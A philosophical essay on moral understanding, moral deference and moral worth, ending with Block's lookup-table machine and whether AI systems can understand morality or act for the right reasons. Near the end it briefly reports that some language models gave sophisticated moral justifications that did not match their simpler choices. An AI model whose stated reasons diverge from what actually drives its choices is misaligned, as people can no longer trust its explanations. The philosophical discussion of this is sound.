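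Dishaw compares Anna with Xavier, a photojournalist on the same team, to answer the objection that Anna understands a different moral fact, such as why it is usually wrong to cause other people emotional pain. Xavier understands this general fact just as well, but when he decides whether to tell his own family about the trip, he gives their worry no weight. He may be so excited about the work that he hasn't thought of them, or he may resent how closely they watched over him as a child and have learned to ignore their fears. Anna understands something about her decision that Xavier doesn't understand about his.

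A better reply is that Anna understands why lying to her parents is wrong in one respect, even though she doesn't think it is wrong overall. People often form such limited judgements before they reach a final verdict, and the judgements can be true even when the verdict is false. Dishaw tests this reply with Jean-Paul Sartre's story about a student in occupied France, whom Dishaw calls Pierre. Pierre wants to join the resistance, but his mother lives alone and is grieving for his older brother, who died in it. Suppose he ought to stay with her but decides to join.

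In one version, Pierre's limited judgements are also false. He thinks that he would be a bad son if he left and that it would be dishonourable to stay while others risked their lives, but Dishaw stipulates that he is being too hard on himself. He still recognises that his mother's needs and his compatriots' sacrifices matter. In another version, he makes no limited judgements at all. When he pictures his friends in danger, it seems to him that he must join them, and when he pictures his mother in her small apartment, it seems just as clear that he must stay. His only settled moral belief is the false one that he ought to join. He therefore understands no moral truth about his situation, but it would be strange to say that he has no moral understanding of it.

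Dishaw admits that the second version is artificial, and most people torn between two duties could say something true about each. But the first version is realistic enough to make his point. People who feel guilty often describe their situation too harshly, in words such as "selfish" or "cowardly", while responding to considerations that do matter.

Anna's case also complicates Waggoner's idea that people understand a decision better the more reasons they grasp. Sue and Joe both reached the right verdict, but Anna may have noticed everything that matters and reached the wrong one because she gave her parents' worry slightly too much weight. A colleague who noticed only that lying is dishonest would reach the right verdict while understanding the choice less well. Understanding therefore depends on how well a person weighs the reasons as well as how many she notices, and a correct verdict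 is only rough evidence of either.

### What it takes to grasp a reason

Dishaw proposes that people in such cases understand a relation in which a fact counts for or against an action. He calls this the Practical Answer to the question of what people understand when they have moral understanding. He accepts that understanding why an act is wrong is also moral understanding, so he doesn't claim that this is the whole answer, but he thinks that grasping reasons is especially important. Learning more about why price gouging is wrong would not make the manager's moral understanding any less deficient.

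Dishaw doesn't offer a full definition of this kind of understanding, but he suggests four conditions that a person must meet to understand how a consideration bears on what to do:

- The consideration is true.
- She is aware of it.
- She thinks of it as having some importance.
- She is disposed to use it correctly when she deliberates.

He illustrates the last two with someone who is deciding on a Sunday morning whether to stay in bed or go jogging. She hears a moving truck outside and remembers that she promised to help a friend move that day. She stops thinking about bed and jogging and starts to wonder what to wear for carrying furniture and whether she will arrive on time. She hasn't deliberated about whether to keep her promise, and didn't need to, but the change in what she attends to shows that she thinks the promise matters.

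The fund manager meets the first two conditions and fails the others. Xavier may fail even the second if he is too excited to think of his family. Anna meets all four fairly well, which is possible because using a consideration correctly is a matter of degree. The conditions also fit Julie, who visits a lonely neighbour and can say only that it's the right thing to do. She treats his loneliness as a reason, and on Dishaw's account that is moral understanding even if she can't explain why his loneliness is a reason.

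Dishaw thinks that equating practical grasp with understanding why makes practical grasp too intellectual. The person who remembers her promise can take it seriously as a reason to help her friend without having a view on why promises create reasons. Philosophers disagree about why they do. Some appeal to a world in which everyone breaks promises when it suits them, and others to the good results of a rule that people keep them. Some reasons may not have any further explanation. If Konstantin believes that his life will be happy and meaningful if he marries Kitty, he can see that this counts in favour of marrying her, even if nothing explains why it does.

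Some moral understanding isn't about what to do now, such as understanding why a friend is kind or why a law is unjust. Dishaw thinks these facts bear on action too, since a friend's kindness is a reason to imitate it and a law's injustice is a reason to oppose similar laws. This stretches the proposal somewhat, because a historian who wants to know why an ancient law was unjust may have no interest in opposing anything, and what she learns seems to be ordinary understanding why. Dishaw can accept this, because he claims only that some moral understanding is about reasons for action.

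### Whether this is knowledge that something is a reason

Dishaw discusses what people understand but leaves open what mental state understanding is. A reductionist can therefore accept his examples and say that what is missing is always knowledge. The manager doesn't know that the wrongness of his plan is a decisive reason against it, since he doesn't believe that it is. Anna knows that her parents' worry counts against telling them the truth. The manager and Anna would differ in what they are able to know, according to the account in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. The reductionist can also identify the knowledge the manager lacks and cite separate evidence that he lacks it, because he openly denies having any such reason against the plan.

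To block this reply, a nonreductionist needs an example of someone who knows that a fact is a reason but doesn't understand how it bears on what to do. Suppose the manager has a mentor whose judgement he trusts completely, and she tells him that the wrongness of an act is always a decisive reason against it. He believes her and would repeat what she said if asked, but he gives it no thought when he plans his next deal. On the ordinary conception of knowledge, he knows that wrongness is a decisive reason, but he isn't disposed to use this reason in deliberation.

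A reductionist can ask what the fund manager would conclude if someone reminded him of the reason against raising the price. If he concluded that he shouldn't raise it, he would resemble a man who knows that today is his wife's birthday but hasn't thought of it all day. If he agreed that the reason was decisive but insisted that he should raise the price anyway, we would doubt that he knew what a decisive reason was. So a person can hardly know that a reason is decisive without seeing what he should do.

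Moral knowledge and moral understanding have more room to differ when the reasons conflict. Anna could know that her parents' worry is a reason to stay silent and that honesty is a reason to speak. A friend could also tell her that honesty matters more in this case. She might still have no idea what to do if the trip were shorter or her father had a weak heart. Eleanor has the same difficulty with fish, and the reductionist has no easier answer to it here.

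The manager may also be like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but not its conclusion. Giving him another premise, that he shouldn't do what is wrong, may not help, because he would still have to use it. A reductionist can reply that all knowledge requires some ability to use what one knows. This is plausible, but then the ability to use reasons well would explain much of the difference between Anna and Xavier.

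In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) responds to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks that claims about what people ought to do often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that people know many of them. Clarke-Doane argues that if this knowledge is simply knowledge of a fact, someone could have it and still have to decide what to do.

This suggests that something other than knowledge takes a person from facts to decisions, which might seem to help nonreductionists. But it may not help Dishaw, who thinks the weak-willed manager's belief that he shouldn't raise the price is enough to show that his understanding is sound. If Clarke-Doane is right, this manager still hasn't settled what to do, and what he lacks might be a decision or a commitment rather than a better understanding of his reasons.

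Belkoniene treats grasp as knowledge based on appreciation, which he connects with being emotionally and motivationally engaged with moral reasons. This gives reductionists a different way to explain practical grasp. Belkoniene could say that the manager who trusts his mentor knows only at second hand that wrongness is a reason, and lacks the knowledge that comes from appreciating it. Grasp would still be a kind of knowledge, but in a richer sense than the ordinary one Hills had in mind. The account may also blur Dishaw's distinction between the two managers, since the weak-willed one might fail to appreciate a reason that he correctly believes he has.

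The child with the cat may be harder for a reductionist to explain than any of these adults. She responds to the cat's pain as a reason, but she may have no concept of a reason, in which case she can't know that the pain is one. A reductionist could say that she knows something simpler, such as that she should let go because it hurts. That is plausible if she can speak, but if she can't yet, it is no clearer that she knows such a proposition than that she has moral understanding.

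### Being one's own moral compass

Hills describes a virtuous person as her own moral compass, rather than someone who merely has access to one because she can ask other people. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, accepts this ideal but denies that understanding why an action is right or wrong is enough to reach it. She argues that a person can meet the intellectual conditions for moral understanding and still have to rely on others' moral testimony. The person must also understand the relevant moral property as it appears in the particular kind of action she is considering. Altepeter holds that neither kind of understanding reduces to the other and that a person can have one without the other.

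Someone might be able to explain very well why exploitation is wrong but have to ask a friend whether a certain unpaid internship is exploitative. Once the friend says it is, she can immediately explain why the company shouldn't offer it. Hills could answer that she lacks one of the six abilities, since she can't judge new cases for herself. But those abilities concern what she can conclude from information about a case, and she has all the information about the internship but can't see that it is exploitative.

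Altepeter and Dishaw both think that understanding why leaves something out, but they mean different things. The fund manager can tell without testimony that his price rise is wrong, and that a competitor's is, so he may well have both of Altepeter's components. His problem is that he still sees no reason to stop. The woman who asks about the internship may have the opposite problem, since she would turn it down as soon as she knew it was exploitative.

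The doctoral dissertation *The Shape of Moral Understanding* (2025) combines these two requirements. It argues that moral understanding involves practical reasoning, which includes an accurate view of one's circumstances and sensitivity to their moral features as well as deliberation. It also gives a role to the concepts and language people have for describing what they see. With a better word than "dishonourable" for what troubled him about staying at home, for example, Pierre might have given his friends' sacrifices their proper weight and stayed with his mother.

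## The person who always asks a reliable adviser

The woman who has to ask whether an unpaid internship is exploitative can act well once she has her answer. Someone could live like this, asking a reliable adviser about every moral question she meets and doing whatever the adviser recommends. She would probably act better than most people. If she still lacks something important, that would help show why the difference between moral knowledge and moral understanding matters.

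In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that guides people through moral questions as a map app guides them through streets. A user types in a question, such as whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, and gets the right answer. One user, Gary, wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his own judgement. He doesn't have the patience to study moral theory, and he fears that if he did, he would make a subtle mistake and defend it confidently. So he puts every moral question to Google Morals and follows the answer. Howell is happy to depend on a map app, but he thinks there is something wrong with depending on Google Morals.

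Sliwa discusses a similar character in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. Sara is very bad at reaching true moral judgements on her own, but she has reliable advisers and willingly defers to them. (Riaz's Sara, by contrast, is the one who gives good advice.)

Moral deference is adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without working out the reasons. Howell adds that the belief must continue to depend on the other person's. If Gary reads an answer in an app, sees why it is right and would now believe it without the app, he is no longer deferring. People can also defer to their past selves. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But it seems odd for him to readopt the view that abortion is wrong simply because he discovers he once held it. He has no reason to suspect his earlier self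 of manipulating him, so distrust of other people can't fully explain why moral deference seems odd.

Some kinds of deference seem odder than others. Someone who accepts an expert's view on eating meat because the expert knows how much animals suffer is deferring about biology rather than morality. Someone who asks her priest how to weigh honesty against honouring her parents already cares about both and relies on him to do the weighing. Howell is most troubled by people who take their basic values from someone else, as Gary would if he had to look up whether suffering is bad.

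### Why a person might need to see the reasons herself

Gary's beliefs are true and come from a reliable source, so it is hard to deny that he has moral knowledge. The philosopher Robert Hopkins suggests that the best case against deference is that Gary has this knowledge but shouldn't use it. On this view, people should grasp the moral reasons behind a belief for themselves before relying on it. Hopkins leaves open whether the case succeeds. As Hills notes, Hopkins treats this requirement as moral, so Gary could break it without being irrational.

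Similar requirements exist outside morality. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, gives the example of a scholar reviewing a manuscript who knows that the second reviewer is better placed to judge it. She would have good evidence for her verdict if she copied his, but she still shouldn't copy it. A reviewer, however, has agreed to give her own verdict. Howell has Gary reply to this sort of comparison that he never signed up to be a deep moral deliberator, and that if this is his job, he quits.

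Hopkins's requirement therefore needs support, and Hills offers three reasons for valuing moral understanding that could provide it. One is moral worth, the credit she denies to a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone else says it is right. Another is virtue, since a virtuous person judges for herself what is right.

The third reason, which Hills gives in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, is that people should be able to justify themselves to others. Suppose Gary breaks a promise to help a friend move house because Google Morals advised him to visit his sick aunt instead. If he can only cite the app, his friend may feel that he hasn't answered her. Howell thinks people expect each other to give reasons of their own even when each thinks the other is wrong. Gary could read her an explanation from the app, which might satisfy her. But he would have to consult the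 app again if she asked whether he would have done the same for a cousin with a cold.

Hills thinks that a virtuous person would rarely trust moral testimony, but that doing so is sometimes acceptable, and she does not conclude that Gary should delete the app. She compares moral judgement with temperance. A temperate person has one glass of wine and stops, but someone who can't stop at one may do better not to start. Similarly, some people should practise making their own moral judgements, while others should find someone who can tell them what to do.

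### Why deferring is often the best thing to do

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that relying on other people's moral judgement is much more common and much less strange than Gary's story suggests. Few people would object if an engaged couple asked a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. Few would object, either, if a girl who couldn't tell whether her friends were teasing a new classmate or bullying her asked someone else.

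Sliwa gives two reasons for asking. One is bias, since the couple will save money if they decide the request is fair. Thinking harder may not help, because the same bias could affect their further thoughts or lead them to talk themselves out of good advice. The other is that some people are better at making certain moral distinctions, often because they have had more practice. Doctors learn to read X-rays by looking at many of them, and someone with several siblings may likewise have had more practice at recognising unfair treatment.

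Sliwa thinks the cases that make deference look bad have something else wrong with them. Sam sees a child drowning and can't decide whether saving her is worth ruining his expensive suit, so he phones a friend, who tells him to save her. It is disturbing that Sam needs to ask, but since he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Sliwa compares him with Mark, who has met plenty of clever women but still has to ask a male friend whether women are less intelligent than men. Mark's question is troubling in the same way, even though it is not a moral one.

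Sliwa explains Eleanor's case by appeal to the controversy over whether eating meat is wrong. If equally distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, the owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. Similarly, Eleanor can't settle whether eating meat is wrong by believing whichever friend she happens to ask.

Fileva suggests that Sliwa faces a dilemma. If the answer to a moral question is obvious, something is wrong with a person who has to ask, and if it is controversial, testimony isn't a reliable way to find out. That seems to leave no questions on which people may defer. But the wedding question is in between, since the couple find it hard while a sensible outsider might not.

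Fileva's other argument is more persuasive. We don't mind if a diner lets a friend work out the tip just to save himself the trouble, but we would mind if he let the friend settle a moral question for the same reason. Fileva concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can overcome, but none against deferring about ordinary facts. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that moral testimony raises any distinctive puzzle. Even if Fileva is right, Gary has a better reason to defer than convenience, because he expects to make mistakes without the app.

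In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that people like Gary may be obliged to defer because everyone has a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of acting wrongly. If Gary knows that the app is more reliable than he is, relying on his own judgement increases the risk that he will wrong someone. If he did so, he would be like a driver with poor eyesight who leaves his glasses at home because he wants to see the road for himself. Enoch therefore holds that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable as well as permissible.

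This argument is compatible with moral understanding being very valuable. If Gary doesn't know what to do, he doesn't understand why he should do it either, so he loses no understanding by accepting an answer. Knowing the answer may even help him understand, just as a student may find it easier to construct a proof once she knows that the theorem is true. And if Gary already understands why something is wrong, a reliable source that agrees with him may stop him from talking himself out of that view. The value of understanding gives him a reason to also work out why the answer is right, but no reason to refuse the answer, though someone who always has the app with him may well not go further.

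### Whether people deserve credit for acting on advice

Howell thinks arguments like the one about the shopkeeper fail to distinguish two kinds of people. Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. She learned this from the priest, but he is not part of her reason for being honest. Howell thinks most people who learn from testimony are like Sally.

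Hills could reply that even Sally's reason isn't quite the right one, because a lie is wrong on account of something other than its wrongness, such as how it treats the person who hears it. So the disagreement is about whether someone can earn full credit for doing the right thing because it is right.

Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that a person who always asks a reliable adviser can act with moral worth. On Sliwa's "Rightness Condition", an action has moral worth if and only if the agent is motivated by a concern to do what is right and by her knowledge that the action is right. Sally meets this condition, and so does Gary if he knows that Google Morals is reliable.

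In her earlier article, Sliwa also points out that asking for advice can itself deserve credit. Someone who refused to ask because he wanted his action to have more moral worth would deserve blame. If Sam had relied on his own poor judgement with a phone in his hand, he would have risked the child's life, even if he happened to decide to save her. Sliwa thinks worrying whether Sam gets full credit for acting on his friend's advice is as odd as worrying whether a weak swimmer gets full credit for calling a stronger one to the rescue.

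Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend a third view, that an action has moral worth when the agent responds to the features that make it right, whatever she believes about its rightness. Arpaly's best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to do it. He tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on board, and afterwards he feels he has done wrong. Arpaly thinks that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself during the journey, and protects him for this reason. If so, Huck responds to what makes his action right while believing that it is wrong.

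The table shows what the accounts imply about Huck and about someone like Gary.

| Account | Gary acts on reliable advice that an act is right | Huck protects Jim |
|---|---|---|
| Hills | No moral worth, because he doesn't grasp why the act is right | Apparently none, because he doesn't judge that protecting Jim is right |
| Sliwa | Moral worth, if he cares about doing right and knows that the act is right | Moral worth only if he somehow knows that protecting Jim is right |
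| Arpaly | No moral worth, if only the rightness of the act moves him | Moral worth |
| Markovits | Moral worth in at least some cases, because good advice can be a right-making reason | Moral worth |

Sliwa believes that her account handles Huck's case well. It seems to leave her two options. She can say that Huck knows he ought to protect Jim, despite his professed convictions, or that his action lacks moral worth even though it reflects well on him. Neither option is absurd, but the first requires Huck to know something that he sincerely denies.

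There is also some reason to require knowledge. Suppose a man gives his neighbour a lift to hospital because the neighbour needs help, but would just as readily have helped him load a stolen television into a van. He responds to the feature that makes the lift right, but it seems partly luck that he does the right thing. Arpaly can answer that the man's willingness to help with the television reflects his general character, and that on this occasion he still helped for a good reason.

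Markovits compares moral advice to a prescription to explain why it can provide the right reason. A doctor has good evidence that a medicine will work, and once she tells her patient to take it, he too has a good reason to take it. Hills replies that the doctor has medical expertise the patient lacks, and that it isn't clear how Markovits could recognise the corresponding difference between a moral adviser and the person she advises. But Markovits could surely say that the adviser is wiser and that both deserve credit.

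The third view therefore supports Hills only in part. Arpaly agrees with her that Gary is missing something, but Huck has it even though he cannot explain why he should protect Jim and does not even believe that he should. This looks more like Dishaw's practical grasp of a reason than Hills's six abilities.

### What may be missing from Gary's character

Howell accepts that Gary should often defer and that what he then does need not be wrong. He thinks the fault is in Gary himself and isn't mainly a lack of understanding. His example is Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel has to ask Google Morals whether causing unnecessary pain is bad. Once he has a few basic answers, he can explain and defend moral verdicts for hours, so he seems to have the six abilities. Yet he is, if anything, stranger than Gary. Howell does find Ursula admirable. She closely resembles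 Sliwa's Julie, in that she is hopeless at explanations but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

Howell's explanation is that beliefs people acquire by deferring tend to be isolated from the rest of their character. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give and is glad when she does. Gary may learn that he should give, and do so, but resent it. Howell compares him to someone who accepts a critic's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but is bored by it. Even when Gary acts well, his actions reflect only one virtue, his concern to get things right, not generosity or honesty.

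Hills replies that the same isolation can occur without deference. Someone might see for themselves that helping the needy is right and not care much, while someone who learned it from a friend might be moved to help. Trusting a friend could also be a first step towards a better character. This is a good answer about a single piece of advice, but it is less convincing about Gary, who asks every time. People usually become generous partly by noticing what others need and deciding what to give, and Gary never practises deciding.

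On Howell's account, Urkel is also a problem for both sides of the dispute about knowledge. If Urkel understands why cruelty is wrong, then understanding doesn't provide everything we want from a good person. If he doesn't, then understanding requires some connection to feeling or motivation that isn't on Hills's list.

### What it takes to choose an adviser

Sliwa must also explain why Sara isn't a counterexample to the account in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. If moral understanding is just the ability to acquire moral knowledge, Sara seems to have plenty of it, since she can always ask her adviser, yet we would hardly say that she does.

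Sliwa answers that Sara can gain moral knowledge from her advisers only if she already has some moral competence. If she can't tell reliable advisers from unreliable ones, she has picked a good one only by luck, like the pupil who happened to get the accurate textbook. Doctors and lawyers have qualifications that patients and clients can check, but there is "no external seal of moral approval", so Sara must recognise kindness, generosity and good sense herself. She must also judge whether an adviser is sincere and wants to advise her well, and these are moral qualities too.

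This is hard to reconcile with Sliwa's earlier article, which says that people as morally insensitive as Sam can safely rely on others even if they are bad at judging whom to trust, because almost anyone's moral judgement is better than theirs. A severely colour-blind person can likewise ask nearly anyone what colour a shirt is. Both claims can be true, because how much judgement Sara needs to find a reliable adviser depends on the people around her. She needs good judgement if they are plausible charlatans, but very little if they are mostly sensible. She can also ask someone she trusts to recommend an adviser.

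Google Morals could have the outside certification that human advisers lack. Howell argues that something would be wrong with people who simply deferred to the app, even if they knew it was reliable. Suppose a respected institute has tested it thoroughly and certified it. The testers would need moral competence, but Gary could trust the certificate without it, as a patient can trust a doctor's licence without medical knowledge. He could then gain moral knowledge without first judging anyone's kindness or good sense, so Sliwa's answer would fail in his case.

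Sliwa has another answer, which holds even with the guarantee. In her example, someone tells Sara that a remark is "ableist", a word Sara has never come across. Like the layperson who heard the diagnosis of lung cancer, Sara can learn only what her concepts allow. She may learn that the sentence is true and that it is some sort of criticism, but not what the criticism is. Gary could have the same trouble with many of the app's answers. If he has little moral competence, he may learn that an act is wrong but not enough about why to count as understanding it. But if he has all the necessary concepts and reads every explanation, he is much like the pupil who accepted every step of the proof, and Sliwa again has to say what he doesn't know.

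Gary would also have to know when to ask and what to include. Some moral understanding is therefore useful even to people with a perfect adviser, because it helps them notice moral questions and describe them properly. Xavier, the photojournalist who gave no weight to his family's fears, might never have thought of typing in a question about them. If Emma had asked whether she might make a joke about a talkative neighbour, without mentioning that Miss Bates was poor and that others were listening, the answer would not have applied to the joke she had in mind. An adviser who followed Gary around and spoke up unprompted would remove this need. Gary might then never act wrongly, and any remaining complaint would have to be about his credit, his character or his ability to answer to other people.

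### Whether anyone works morality out alone

People who feel uneasy about Gary usually contrast him with someone who works out her moral beliefs for herself. Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, defends a view on which nobody does this from scratch. According to this view, "testimonial foundationalism", being told that an act is wrong gives a person justification for believing it, and moral beliefs have no other basic source of justification. People can presumably still reason about morality, but their reasoning must start from what others have told them. Jones argues only that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss the view, and doesn't claim to show that it is true.

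Jones's most interesting argument is about child prodigies. If people could discover moral truths by intuition or reasoning, as mathematicians seem to discover mathematical ones, we would expect a few gifted children to become morally wise almost unaided. Mathematics has had prodigies such as Terence Tao, but no child has written a great work of moral philosophy, and adults don't go to children for moral advice. Jones says his view predicts this, while defenders of rival views have to explain it away.

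Aristotle had a different explanation. Young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise, he said, because practical wisdom requires experience, which takes time. This seems at least as good as Jones's explanation. Diplomacy has no child prodigies either, and nobody concludes from this that diplomats can learn only from what others tell them.

An obvious objection concerns the first person who ever made a moral claim. Jones calls him Ugg and has him tell Grugg that it is wrong to harm fellow cave dwellers. Nobody had told Ugg this, so on Jones's view he had no justification for believing it, and it is hard to see how he could have given Grugg any. Jones replies with an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately. Her pupils come to know that evolution is true, though she doesn't, so a speaker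 can give listeners knowledge that she lacks. Ugg therefore only had to be reliable, and Jones thinks every theory of moral knowledge has to explain how people became reliable about morality.

But the teacher is reliable because she is passing on what biologists have found out, and Ugg had no one else's findings to pass on. If he was reliable anyway, something in his own experience or thinking must have given him access to moral facts, and it is puzzling why that could not have given him some justification too. Jones also admits that, on his view, someone could make a moral claim without any justification, hear it later from a person who had believed him, and so become justified in believing it himself.

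Huck's case is also difficult for the view. Nearly everyone has told him that helping a slave escape is wrong, and nobody has told him the opposite. Jones could reply that Huck has also heard that people should stand by their friends, and that he could reason from that. But Huck seems to have learned what matters most from living on a raft with Jim.

Jones leaves objections about deference and autonomy for another occasion. Even if his view is correct, it doesn't imply that everyone is like Gary, because deference depends on what sustains a belief as well as where it came from. Most people first learned that cruelty is wrong from a parent. If they later found out that this parent was a poor judge of right and wrong, very few would start to doubt that cruelty is wrong. Gary would have to doubt nearly all his moral beliefs if he found out that Google Morals was unreliable.

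## A machine with every right answer stored

Google Morals gives Gary the right answer to every moral question he types in. Gary may not understand the answers, and whether the app does may depend on how it produces them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that uses perhaps the simplest method, looking up every reply in a stored list.

Block's machine holds typed conversations that last up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which the second speaker's remarks all make sense. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

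- Someone types a sentence, A.
- The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
- The person replies with C.
- The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Suppose the programmers replace Aunt Bertha with Mary, who can explain why eating meat is wrong and can judge new cases. They write down what Mary would say in every possible conversation about right and wrong, and Mary is never mistaken. If Eleanor asks the machine about meat, it types that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. It has a good answer about fish too. Its moral performance is perfect, since all its outputs are morally appropriate, but moral competence means producing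 such outputs because of the morally relevant considerations.

Nobody could build this machine. Block supposes there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, so a hundred-sentence conversation could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A single possible machine with that capacity and no intelligence would refute that idea.

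### Who worked out the answers

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. We can't judge the man's intelligence from these games. Similarly, when the machine types that eating farmed salmon is probably wrong, it is repeating a conclusion that a programmer reached, perhaps decades earlier.

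An obvious objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block answers that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own and not her parents'. He also allows that Martians might process information very differently from humans and still be intelligent. He rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every reply.

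*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, it can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished the list. Block replies that an intelligent person can also be ignorant of the news, as Robinson Crusoe was. The moral version of the machine is even harder to expose. It has no record of a new kind of fish farm invented after the list was finished, but a user can describe the farm, and the list already contains Mary's response to every description short enough to type.

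### Two meanings of "without grasp"

Whether the machine could understand morality without grasping anything depends on whether grasping means having Hills's six abilities or having some further mental state beyond knowledge.

Hills defines understanding as requiring grasp, which she thinks consists of the six abilities. On her account, a system without them could at most know why eating meat is wrong, as Eleanor does, or produce correct sentences about it. Sliwa doesn't accept this definition. She thinks Julie, who can hardly explain anything, understands a great deal, so a system might also understand without having all six abilities.

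The machine does not obviously lack them, though. If a user types that a fish farm causes its salmon great pain, the machine types that eating those salmon is probably wrong, which looks like drawing a conclusion about a similar case. When Mary draws that conclusion, her belief about the pain leads her to it, but in the machine the sentence about pain only helps to locate the next sentence. If the programmers had stored a salmon recipe there, the machine would have typed the recipe.

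Hills can therefore say that the machine only seems to have the abilities. But then she can't define the abilities just by what a person is able to say. She also has to say something about what happens in Mary's mind when Mary uses them, and a reductionist will suggest that Mary uses what she knows.

Reductionists hold that moral understanding consists of moral knowledge and involves no further mental state, in Mary or in the machine. A reductionist who says that a machine could understand morality without such a state is therefore making the same claim she makes about people. To judge whether the machine understands, she would ask whether it knows anything, and how much.

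An encyclopedia contains a lot of information about fish but doesn't know any of it, and the machine's list seems similar. Knowing something normally involves believing it. But as Semler (2025) explains in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, philosophers disagree about what belief is. Some think a belief is an internal representation of a proposition. Others think it is a state with the right causal relations to other mental states, sensory inputs and behaviour. On a third view, having beliefs requires only the right patterns of behaviour.

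If the third view is right, the machine might believe everything Mary says, at least if typing counts as the right behaviour. Since the programmers were reliable, it might even know these things. A reductionist who held this view might then have to say that the machine understands why eating meat is wrong. This seems a better reason to reject the view, or to require much more varied behaviour for belief, than to accept that the machine understands.

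### The question about fish

Suppose someone tells a system that factory farming is wrong because it makes animals suffer, then asks whether it is wrong to eat fish. The system replies that eating farmed salmon is probably wrong if the fish suffer in their crowded tanks, that eating a wild fish that dies quickly is less worrying, and that eating an oyster may not be worrying at all if it can't feel pain. This is a good answer, but the main accounts of moral understanding differ over what else must be true of the system for it to understand.

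If understanding consists of abilities, the system understands only if it based its verdict on the salmon's suffering. Its answer should change if it is told that salmon feel nothing, and stay the same if it is told only that they are ugly. But the machine with the stored answers would pass any such test, because its programmers anticipated every version of the question. We would have to look inside the machine to find out that the suffering played no part in its answers.

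If understanding means having enough knowledge, the system must know enough about why eating the salmon is wrong. How much is enough depends on the occasion. At dinner, knowing that salmon suffer in crowded tanks may be enough, but a committee on fish welfare would expect the system to distinguish this suffering from the harm done by parasites or a slow death.

If feeling is part of understanding, the system must also be disposed to feel something like dismay at the suffering. Typing that it was horrified would not show that it has this disposition, because the programmers could have stored that sentence too.

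On Dishaw's account of practical bearing, the system has to treat the suffering as a reason when deciding what to do. Suppose it also orders a family's groceries and can choose the main course. If it explains very well what is wrong with farmed salmon but gives this no weight when choosing between salmon and beans, it resembles the fund manager who sees no reason to stop. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a related mismatch in some language models, which gave sophisticated moral justifications for much less sophisticated choices.

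But considerate shopping wouldn't prove that the system understands. Block argues that a stored list could control a robot as well as a conversation. A robot's sensors can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given period, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for every possible sequence of inputs.

| Account | What it requires of the system | What would count against understanding |
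|---|---|---|
| Abilities (Hills) | It can reach the verdict from the reason, and do the same in similar cases | Its verdict doesn't depend on the reason it gives |
| Amount of knowledge (Sliwa) | It knows enough, for the occasion, about why eating the fish is wrong | It has no beliefs, is right only by luck, or can't tell one kind of harm from another |
| Feeling (Callahan and others) | It is disposed to respond to the suffering with fitting feelings | It can't feel anything |
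| Practical bearing (Dishaw) | It uses the suffering correctly as a reason when it decides what to do | It gives the suffering no weight in its decisions |

### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that robots could never replicate human moral judgement. Semler explains that they share McDowell's view that morality can't be codified in rules, so they conclude that nobody could program a machine to deliberate about it.

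Semler replies that this is a problem only for machines programmed to follow moral rules, and a machine need not be programmed that way. Language models, for example, learn mostly from text and don't mechanically apply a list of moral rules. The machine with the stored answers doesn't need moral rules either, because its programmers judge every case separately. So even if morality can't be codified, a machine could in principle give the right answer every time.

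Another argument from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser is harder to answer. They hold that AI systems can't act for the right reasons, and that morality sometimes requires people to have the right intentions. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, illustrates the difficulty with a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because he knows the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet isn't a moral one. Semler thinks chatbots are always in this position. Their developers train them to produce responses that people rate highly, so a chatbot that refuses to write something racist is responding to those ratings, not to what is wrong with racism.

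Someone could object that children also learn from praise and scolding. Semler answers that children learn to reflect critically on moral principles as they grow up, and that training a chatbot on people's ratings doesn't seem to give it this ability.

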